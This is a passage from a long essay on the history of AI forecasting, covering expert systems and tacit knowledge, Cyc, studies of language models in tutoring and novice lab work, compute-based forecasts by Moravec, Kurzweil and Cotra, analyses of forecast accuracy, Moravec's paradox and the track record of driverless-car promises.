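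Roger Schank, also of Yale, was more worried. McDermott and colleagues record that he told the audience about a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-system companies. The developer believed that such programs contained everything a person knows. When Schank said that nobody knew how to do that yet, the developer replied that this was what expert systems *were*. Schank expected large companies to set up AI groups with barely trained staff, get poor results and complain to the government. He also admitted that one of his own forecasts had failed. Ten years earlier, a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it in ten years. He now suspected that fifty might not be enough.

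Others were calmer. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected some companies to fail but government funding to continue and probably grow. John McDermott doubted that disappointed customers would abandon the technology, since they would still have something useful. When a member of the audience asked which expert systems besides R1 were in successful use, McDermott named several but could not say how much their owners used them or how much money they saved. He predicted that the list would be much longer in a few years, which proved true for his main example, the Digital Equipment Corporation.

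Much of the worst case that Drew McDermott had described then happened. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers on which many companies ran their expert systems, began to collapse in 1987. DARPA cut its spending on AI in the same period, and many start-ups closed. McDermott deserves credit for describing the danger, but he did not predict it, because he thought it unlikely.

The crash is poor evidence that experts cannot state what they know, because tacit knowledge was probably not its main cause. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* attributes the crash to the cost of special hardware, which could not compete with cheap desktop computers. This explains why the hardware companies failed better than it explains why customers lost interest in the programs, and the labour of maintaining thousands of rules must have contributed.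 But companies still use hand-written rules to calculate taxes and screen loan applications, usually without calling them AI.

### Writing down common sense

Cyc, Lenat's database of common sense, is a better test, because its staff did not have to sell anything quickly and worked on it for decades. Lenat began it in 1984 because expert systems failed absurdly outside their fields. He liked the example of a medical program that would diagnose a rusty car with measles. He hoped that a program with enough background knowledge could learn the rest by reading.

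In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By 2017, IEEE Spectrum reports, it had 1.5 million terms and 24.5 million rules, nearly a hundred times as many rules as he had estimated, and was nowhere near general intelligence. The forecast was badly wrong even though it was specific and Lenat controlled the project.

Cyc failed for a different reason from the one that troubled the interviewers. Anyone can say that a dead person stays dead, or that a glass of water should be carried upright, and Cyc's staff stated millions of such facts. But they could not foresee every fact that a program would need, or write rules for which facts matter in a given situation. They also had to divide the facts into separate contexts, so that "there are no vampires" did not contradict "Dracula is a vampire". People may be able to state each piece of common sense without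 being able to explain how they use it.

### The argument and its weak premise

The lesson that many people drew from expert systems can be set out in three steps.

1. People cannot state much of what they know how to do.
2. A machine can use only knowledge that somebody has stated.
3. So machines cannot do the tasks that depend on the rest.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. MYCIN and R1 do not refute it, because people could state enough of the knowledge those tasks required. When people write a program by hand, somebody has to state the knowledge it uses, almost by definition.

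In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this argument to explain how computers had changed employment. Computers had taken over much of the work of bookkeepers, clerks and assembly-line workers, who follow procedures that a programmer can write down. Computers had done much less to replace managers, who rely on judgment and persuasion, or cleaners, who have to see what is in a room and adapt to it. Employment had therefore grown in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations and shrunk in middle-paid ones. This is a good account of the decades before 2014, when most software consisted of hand-written rules.

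Autor knew that engineers had two ways around the problem. They could simplify the surroundings so that the machine needed less skill, as when a warehouse gives robots a clear floor and marked shelves. Or they could let the machine learn from examples. He was cautious about learning because its results in 2014 were uneven and researchers disagreed about whether more data and computing power would be enough. One of his examples was recognising a chair. No list of features such as legs, a seat and a back fits every chair and nothing else, and some researchers thought a machine would have to work out what a chair is for.

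Programs were already getting better at recognising objects in pictures. ImageNet was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including folding chairs, rocking chairs and barber's chairs, with five guesses allowed for each photograph. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. IEEE Spectrum reports that many entrants were down to 5 per cent by 2017, when the organisers ended the contest. These networks learned from labelled photographs, without being told what a chair is for.

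The same method would change how a program like MYCIN gets its rules. A developer would collect thousands of cases in which a laboratory had later identified the organism, and an algorithm would use them to estimate how strongly three signs point to *Bacteroides*. It would no longer matter that a specialist could not justify the figure of 0.6. A machine can use knowledge that nobody has stated, so the argument from tacit knowledge fails as it stands. A weaker version survives, limited to tasks for which people can neither state the knowledge nor provide examples or feedback. Forecasters who use it have to show that the examples or feedback will be missing.

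### Is unstated skill the valuable part?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, turns the old argument around. Quan Cheng, of Tsinghua University, agrees with Polanyi that people cannot write skill down as rules, and concludes that this is why language models are useful. He reasons by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
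2. Then a set of readable rules would describe its behaviour for every input.
3. Such a set of rules would amount to an expert system.
4. But expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So no such set of rules exists, and the models' valuable abilities are the ones that rules cannot capture.

The argument's weak step is the comparison with expert systems. Forty years of experience show that the systems people built, with hundreds or even millions of rules, were weaker than language models, but not that every possible set of rules would be. A set with trillions of rules, each readable by itself, might match a language model and still be useless as an explanation, because nobody could understand the whole set. Even if the argument worked, it would show only that rules leave something out, and they could still capture some of what is valuable.

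Cheng also uses a parable from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic, to explain why skill should be impossible to write down. In it, Cook Ding carves an ox perfectly. The best angle of his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just used. Cheng thinks that separate if-then rules cannot capture quantities that vary continuously and affect one another. But Polanyi's formula for the cyclist relates three such quantities in one line. Physicists write longer equations for systems in which everything affects everything else, and computers solve them step by step. Cook Ding's skill may be too complicated for anyone to write out, but the parable gives no reason to think that doing so is impossible in principle.

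A weaker version of Cheng's claim is convincing. When a few hundred rules are enough, ordinary software can already do the job cheaply. Machine learning adds most where nobody has managed to write the rules, so its most useful results will tend to be hard to explain.

### Advice drawn from what tutors do

If skilled people cannot describe what they do, an observer may be able to. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing collection of 700 online conversations between tutors and children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ends with the child making a mistake, and expert tutors had written how they would respond.

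The researchers who made the collection had also interviewed four experts and turned their accounts into a three-step framework: identify the kind of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations, with replies from both novices and experts, to the language model GPT-4o and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, such as acknowledging the child's effort before correcting the mistake. For comparison, the model also wrote guidance without seeing any conversations, and three-step guidance based on the conversations.

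They then recruited 500 people online who had never tutored mathematics, and kept 456 after checks on attention and compliance. Each person received one kind of guidance or none, and wrote replies to five children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap between novice and expert is the expert's score minus the average of the novice's two scores for the same conversation.

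| Guidance | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Model's steps, without conversations | 0.48 |
| Model's steps from conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Experts' own framework | 0.43 |
| Model's steps from conversations, no limit | −0.09 |

The model's unrestricted guidance, based on conversations, beat the experts' framework by 0.52 points, a statistically significant difference. Without the conversations, the model's guidance was about as good as the experts', so the conversations did help.

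The gain is less impressive than the paper's title suggests. The advantage was 0.82 points for caring, which implies only about 0.2 for usefulness, too little to distinguish from chance. About 60 per cent of replies in the successful group began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", a habit that experts could easily describe. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from two university websites did about as well overall as the guidance from the conversations. At least one set of tips did better on caring, but the tips were clearly worse on usefulness. The experts' framework listed encouragement as one of about ten options, while the model's version made it a direct instruction, so part of the gain may come from clearer presentation rather than from hidden knowledge.

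GPT-4o also did the main scoring. In a check on 40 replies, experienced human tutors gave similar overall rankings, with a correlation of 0.71, but agreed less with GPT-4o about usefulness, at 0.54. The study did not measure whether children learned anything. It still gives some reason to think that knowledge an expert fails to express can sometimes be put into words, because an observer, human or not, may notice what the expert leaves out.

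### Novices in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work, which takes manual skill, unlike writing a kind reply. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either only the internet or the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and some general skills in using language models, and had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use.

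The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they got, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with language models got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. A small benefit is more likely than none, but a large one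 is unlikely.

Tacit knowledge is one possible explanation for the modest result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice learns sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, more easily from a demonstration than from text. This fits Polanyi's view that a learner who has instructions must still find the knack.

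The results for individual tasks fit the argument from tacit knowledge less well. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because it relies on tacit skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55 per cent of the internet group managed it, far more than the researchers had expected, as did 69 per cent of those with language models. The models seemed to help most on this task, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They did badly at assembling DNA, where participants needed the right sequences and chemicals. This information can be written down exactly, but the models often got it wrong. Later models may make fewer such errors, and a novice with the right list of materials would get further without any gain in manual skill.

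The trial also measured how well people learned from the models, which is different from what the models could do themselves. Similarly, if a pupil could not apply the maxims of Ryle's clever chess player, that would not show that the player was bad at chess.

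## Forecasts from computing power, and the claim that AI is always twenty years away

During the expert-system boom, the few people who published dates for human-level AI took them from the price of computers. The three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 that Muehlhauser examined, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all extrapolated computer power to the level of the human brain. The method has three steps. A forecaster

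1. estimates how many operations a second a computer would need to match a brain,
2. works out how fast the price of computing is falling, and
3. reads off the year in which a machine that powerful becomes affordable.

The method never requires anyone to state what an expert knows, so it avoids the problem that troubled the builders of expert systems.

### Moravec's arithmetic

In the early 1970s Moravec was writing programs that estimated distance from pairs of images, and he found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow to do this in real time. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that this put him at odds with most of the field. McCarthy, his adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory.

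The clearest version of the calculation is from the 1990s. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina reports on about a million points in an image, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina would take

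1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, instructions a second for the whole brain.

In 1990, according to Moravec, $1,000 bought a computer that executed a million instructions a second. The target speed was 10⁸ times higher, or about 26.6 doublings away. Computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and roughly every 12 months in the late 1990s. Counting from 1990, a $1,000 computer would reach the target in 2043, 2030 or 2017 at these respective rates. Moravec expected it before 2030.

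Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running three trillion instructions a second, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, so he took the nearly equal strength of Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for his estimate. This is a weak check, since a tenth or a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

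Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. Moravec's were 10¹² in 1974, 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in 1998. Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* multiplies up to 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections each and 100 firings a second, which gives 10¹⁷. But exponential growth reduces the effect of such errors on the forecast date. If computers double in power every 18 months, an estimate that is ten times too low moves the date by only five years, and the whole range from 10¹² to 10¹⁷ corresponds to only 25 years.

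### The computers came roughly on time

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010. Moravec reports that Virginia Tech reached that speed in 2004 for about $6 million, by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. His 1998 target for a $1,000 machine has also more or less been reached. By 2025, graphics cards at about that price could do over 100 trillion of the low-precision operations that neural networks use each second, although these operations are not quite the same as Moravec's instructions.

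His dates for intelligent machines have a worse record. In 1974 he thought engineers could match the brain in about ten years by wiring together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers, for a few billion dollars. In 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he wrote that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". The 1974 forecast assumed a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, but nobody funded one, so the forecast was never tested. Still, by 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few trillion instructions a second, more than his 1974 estimate for the brain, and none of them could think.

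Moravec's later dates, about 2028 and 2048, have not yet passed. In 1988 he put human equivalence about forty years ahead, because he thought progress depended on the machines that ordinary researchers could afford. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), an imagined dialogue by a prominent writer on AI risk, has him predict human-level AI for about 2010, but the 1988 book gives that date for the supercomputer. In 1998 he compared computing power to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem-proving. He expected it to cover the highest ground, such as hand–eye coordination and social interaction, within another half-century.

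Moravec also correctly observed that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while a typical AI program had only about a million instructions a second throughout, because laboratories bought cheaper machines and more researchers needed them. When AI programs got more computing power, they started to learn. For example, programs that read print in the late 1980s relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters, but later programs with ten times the computing power could learn an unusual typeface from examples. Moravec thought that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" by copying only conscious thought. He agreed with Polanyi that most human skill is unconscious, and concluded that machines would need much more computing power to acquire it.

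### Kurzweil, Bostrom and Legg

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, did the most to make this kind of forecast famous. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, written in about 1992, he expected computers to match the brain's memory in 2019. He thought that by 2040 a personal computer would be able to simulate 10,000 brains, each running 10,000 times faster than a human one. He warned that speed and memory alone would not be enough.

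Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, contains predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. He used the number of connections between neurons to estimate that the brain does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a computer costing about $6,000 in today's money to match the brain's speed in 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with an Apple computer of that year, which did 11 trillion calculations a second and cost more than $10,000. That is about 1/1,800 of the speed he predicted. Counting the low-precision arithmetic of the best graphics cards would narrow the gap considerably, but not close it.

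Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test in 2029. He repeated the date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where he also predicted that machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition in 2045. Language models have already passed a five-minute version of the test, but Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor uses a much harder one. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, and the computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. Few forecasts in this field have such detailed resolution criteria.

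The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same method in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of human-level AI at 10 per cent by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming that no catastrophe stopped research. He has said that he formed his view in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil, and that he expected both computing power and data to grow. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2018, an outcome he had considered 90 per cent likely.

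| Forecast | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978: human equivalence, with a very large effort | about 1988 | Passed; nobody made the effort |
| Moravec, 1988: brain's power in a $10 million machine | before 2010 | Met by 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988: machines equal people | about 2028 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998: brain's power for $1,000 | before 2030 | Roughly met |
| Kurzweil, 1999: brain's power for about $6,000 | 2019 | Missed |
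| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005: computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Met for five minutes; open for the longer test |
| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | about 2033 | Open |
| Legg, 2011: even chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: transformation of human life | 2045 | Open |

### What the method leaves out

A computer as powerful as a brain still needs a program. Yudkowsky makes this point by splitting the problem into three unknowns. In symbols, human-level AI becomes possible in the first year *t* when

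*C*(*t*) ≥ *R*(*K*(*t*)),

where *C* is the available computing power, *K* is what researchers know about building intelligent programs, and *R* is the computing power they would need with that knowledge. Moravec extrapolated *C* and used the brain as his estimate of *R*. But *R* falls as researchers learn more, and nobody knew how large it was or how quickly it was falling. It could even end up below the brain's own power, because a chip can do billions of steps one after another in the time that a neuron does a few hundred.

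In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", meaning steady work by many people, from "insight". Forecasters are fairly good at predicting the results of grind, such as cheaper chips. Nobody can say when an insight will come, which is why mathematicians rarely give dates for solving famous problems. A forecast based on hardware therefore depends on a good argument that no further insight is needed, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often gave no such argument.

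An AI system can use as much computation as a human brain and still be far less capable. At Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²³ operations in its first thirty years. Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that OpenAI used about as many to train GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 wrote fluent text, but it could not do most of what a thirty-year-old can do.

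This mistake makes forecasts too early, but the method can also make them too late. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy developed a much more careful version of the method. She estimated the computing needed to *train* an advanced system, using several comparisons with biology, and allowed for improvements in algorithms. Her target was "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Alexander's earlier essay *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

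Alexander now thinks Cotra's central date was about twenty years too late. She forecast spending on computers and the price of chips well, but she expected algorithms to become only about 30 per cent more efficient each year. According to later data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the figure was about 200 per cent. Because of this and smaller errors, she forecast that the useful computing power for training would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase would take about 12 years at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

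Alexander's verdict is provisional, because transformative AI does not exist and he is comparing Cotra's date mainly with other people's newer forecasts. A reply, *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, objects that Cotra got the hard part, estimating how much computing such a system needs, seriously wrong. The corrected growth rate is also doubtful. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given ability several-fold each year, but calls the existing estimates incredibly uncertain. Forecasters can now roughly estimate how fast *R* is falling, which Moravec could not do, but they still have to guess how far it has to fall.

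### How volunteers scored Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book also makes many predictions about technology in general, which give some evidence about his judgment before 2029 arrives. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. They rated 42 per cent of the statements true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. For a separate group of volunteers, the figures were 30 and 57 per cent. Kurzweil himself counted 102 correct out of 108.

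Part of this gap may arise because the volunteers and Kurzweil count predictions differently. If three statements depend on a fourth that proves false, the volunteers would record four failures where Kurzweil might record one. Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also raise his score. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, though the second took no foresight.

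For 2019 Armstrong used 105 statements, and 34 volunteers returned ratings. Slashdot reports these results:

- 12 per cent true
- 12 per cent weakly true
- 10 per cent impossible to decide
- 15 per cent weakly false
- 52 per cent false.

Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. He predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and that a convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available, and all the volunteers who rated these predictions judged them false. He did well on privacy, predicting both strong encryption and databases that recorded nearly everyone's movements. He also predicted that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely. This was still false in 2019, but a pandemic he had not predicted made it true for a while in 2020.

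Armstrong judged the 2009 results much better than chance, but nobody had worked out what chance would be. A fair baseline would be the predictions that other informed people made in 1999, which the study did not include. One reader noticed that Kurzweil had been too optimistic about hardware and biology but better on software, such as speech recognition and translation, and that several of those software predictions had come true only shortly before 2019. If that pattern is real, his poor overall score is weaker evidence about the 2029 forecast than it seems, because a chatbot does not depend on some of the things he got wrong, such as computers woven into clothing.

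### Is it always twenty years away?

People often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested this with a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance. If a forecaster predicted only a weaker or stronger kind of AI than human-level AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

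Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36 per cent) were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead. This is a real cluster, but nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside it, and gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Of these, 12, or 22 per cent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after that point, about 17 per cent would have fallen in the same range, so the data give the theory little support.

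Armstrong and Sotala's most widely quoted result was that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions, which suggested that expertise in AI was worthless for forecasting it. The result came from misreading a spreadsheet. AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, with options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" meant that the prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgment, which could be the forecaster's own or someone else's. That option applied to 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had attributed to experts. They had attributed the other 33 to non-experts.

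So the same forecaster could be on both sides of the comparison. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil counted as experts when they gave no reasons and as non-experts when they did. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, counted as an expert, but the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong then grouped the forecasters by occupation, using an edited version of the data.

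| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups clearly differ, although each is small. People who were trying to build general intelligence were the most optimistic, and outsiders were the least. People who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to spend a career on it, so the specialists' optimism may have led them to the field rather than come from knowing more. AI Impacts guesses in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that this kind of selection makes the typical forecast in the most optimistic groups about two decades earlier, and that forecasts people volunteer are up to another decade earlier because early dates are more interesting to publish.

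### Who was in the sample

The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. About 70 per cent of the 65 forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted by author came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 were by a close group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection worked for an institute that one of those futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded. The institute had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that people from another network, such as machine-learning researchers, would have found quite different forecasts.

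This weakens the evidence that forecasters have been placing AI about twenty years away for sixty years. If many of the forecasts come from connected people speaking in the same two years, a cluster about twenty years ahead may only mean that this group expected AI in about 2030. Even if the group is wrong, that would be a single mistake rather than a repeated one.

Some forecasters have moved their dates, as the joke also implies, but others have not. Good postponed his, and Moravec's went from about ten years away in the 1970s to about forty in 1988. Kurzweil, however, has kept to 2029 since 1999, so his date has gone from thirty years away to three. Legg has kept to 2028. In 2011 their dates were 18 and 17 years away, well inside the cluster, although neither man habitually said "twenty years".

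## Driverless cars, radiology and household robots

Moravec expected hand–eye coordination to be among the last human abilities machines would match. If he was right, a forecaster who watches computers win at chess or write essays learns little about when they will drive a taxi, read an X-ray or button a shirt. Optimists and sceptics have both given dates for these skills, and many of those dates have passed.

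### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about was difficult or impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that natural selection has given the brain large and efficient machinery for seeing and moving, because animals have had to do both for hundreds of millions of years and those that did them badly left few descendants. This machinery works without conscious effort, which makes the tasks seem simple. Abstract reasoning is much newer, perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people do it slowly, so even a modest machine can compete with them.

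The explanation is plausible, but nobody has properly measured the pattern it explains. That would take a fair sample of tasks, each rated for how hard it is for people and for machines. The famous examples are all easy for one and hard for the other, which leaves out tasks that are easy for both, such as adding two small numbers, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices.

Evolutionary age is also a poor guide to the order in which machines acquired skills. Vision is far older than language, but neural networks became good at labelling photographs about ten years before they could hold a conversation. Evolutionary age can also be used to support opposite forecasts. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the maker of the Roomba, expected dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier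 than 2030, and a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog no earlier than 2048. One of his readers replied that he had the order wrong, because dog-level intelligence evolved many millions of years before dexterous hands and needs much less neural machinery. Moravec's reasoning implies the opposite, that the older ability should be harder to build.

A rival explanation is that machines learn fastest where examples or feedback are easy to get. The internet is full of text and photographs, and a game program gets immediate feedback on whether it has won, but hardly anyone has recorded what a hand feels. On this view, a bodily skill could quite suddenly become easy for machines once somebody finds a way to collect the data, however long ago the skill evolved.

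### Promises about driving

In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself along a public motorway for 20 kilometres at 90 kilometres an hour. Town streets looked much harder. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane wrote that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for tasks such as turning left across oncoming traffic. That year DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best vehicle covered about 7 of the 142 miles. Five vehicles finished the next race, in 2005, and in 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo.

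Promises with specific dates followed, and even cautious observers expected some driverless cars soon. In *Prediction*, a *Fortune* magazine forecast for 2016, VanderMey (2015) thought Japan was the only place where the human driver might disappear entirely that year, thanks to a venture called Robot Taxi.

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Taxi, 2015: rides in Japan, possibly without a driver | 2016 | No driverless service |
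| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015: his 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence | about 2019 | Missed |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | end of 2017 | Missed |
| Waymo and Jaguar, 2018: up to 20,000 cars, enough for a million trips a day | about 2022 | About 38,000 trips a day in 2025 |
| Musk, 2019: a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | None |
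| Jaguar Land Rover, by 2017: fully autonomous cars | 2024 | Missed |

Brooks (2025) counted 2024 as the eleventh year in a row in which Musk had promised full self-driving for the following year. Brooks also kept a slide of 20 dates that executives gave in 2017 for driverless cars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he reports that 18 of the dates had passed and that none of those predictions had come true, even late. His verdict depends partly on a strict standard, under which a car that gets advice from a remote human is not driving itself.

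By a looser standard, driverless taxis exist. In October 2020 Waymo opened a service to the public in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of 2025 it covered parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and the company reported about 14 million trips that year. Waymo promised five more cities for 2026, and in July Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, expected it to keep the promise. None of the ten cities gets much snow. Waymo pulled its cars back from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on 4 July its cars caused traffic jams lasting hours in San Francisco.

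Its competitors in the United States are far behind. Amazon's Zoox serves small areas of Las Vegas and San Francisco. Brooks said in July that every Tesla taxi had a human driver on board or in a car following it. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

Waymo's safety record is good so far. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. These are a company's figures about its own product, though a journal reviewed them and the law requires Waymo to report its crashes. The miles are too few to show much about deaths. About 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven in America, so one would expect only 0.7 deaths in that distance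 even if the cars were no safer than human drivers. The miles are enough to reveal a difference in injuries, even though they are a tiny share of all driving. Brooks had objected to the small share in January 2025, when he pointed out that all the autonomous vehicles in the country had driven only 70 million miles, while Americans drive almost 9 billion every day.

### The people behind the cars

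Three groups of people help Waymo's cars. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote assistants look at a car's camera images and send it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. And when a passenger leaves a door open, Waymo uses an app to pay somebody nearby to close it. The Arizona Daily Star reports that the app mainly helps tow-truck drivers find stranded customers.

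On 20 December 2025 much of San Francisco lost power, and Waymo's cars blocked intersections across the city. The company said its software can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends staff a request for confirmation. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how often its cars need help. Brooks cited reports that they need it once every one or two miles. In February 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, for roughly 3,000 cars. If half of those cars were moving at an average of 10 miles an hour and each sent a request every two miles, the assistants would get 7,500 requests an hour, or one every 34 seconds each. They could keep up only if most requests took a few seconds, so either the reported rate is too high or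 most of the help is trivial.

Brooks was taking delivery of a pallet on his steep, narrow street when an empty Waymo came down the hill and started to squeeze past the lorry, whose load stuck out at the back. He walked straight at the car until it backed up, but it tried twice more. He says any human driver would have seen that the lorry would eventually leave uphill, and would have turned round. After a long pause the car did turn round, and Brooks inferred that a remote assistant had told it to.

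### Did driving need knowledge that no program could have?

In *The Rise of the Machine*, Charles Lowney (2026), a philosopher who follows Polanyi, recalls Dreyfus's claim that computers could never drive cars because driving relies on human skills that nobody can lay out as explicit instructions. He also recalls that the sociologist Harry Collins thought computers would never drive to a destination in traffic because this takes social knowledge. Lowney asks whether driverless taxis prove Dreyfus and Collins wrong and answers "Not really". He thinks they identified real skills but were wrong to think no machine could have them. In his view, a neural network works much as Polanyi said people do, by combining many clues into a whole that nobody can fully take apart.

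That defends their account of skill but undermines their forecast. If a network can acquire something like tacit knowledge, we can't conclude that computers will never drive just because driving requires it. Levy and Murnane were more careful. They doubted only that anyone would find the *rules* for a left turn, and no one has written down a complete set. Engineers instead built cars that make the turn by training networks on millions of miles of recorded and simulated traffic.

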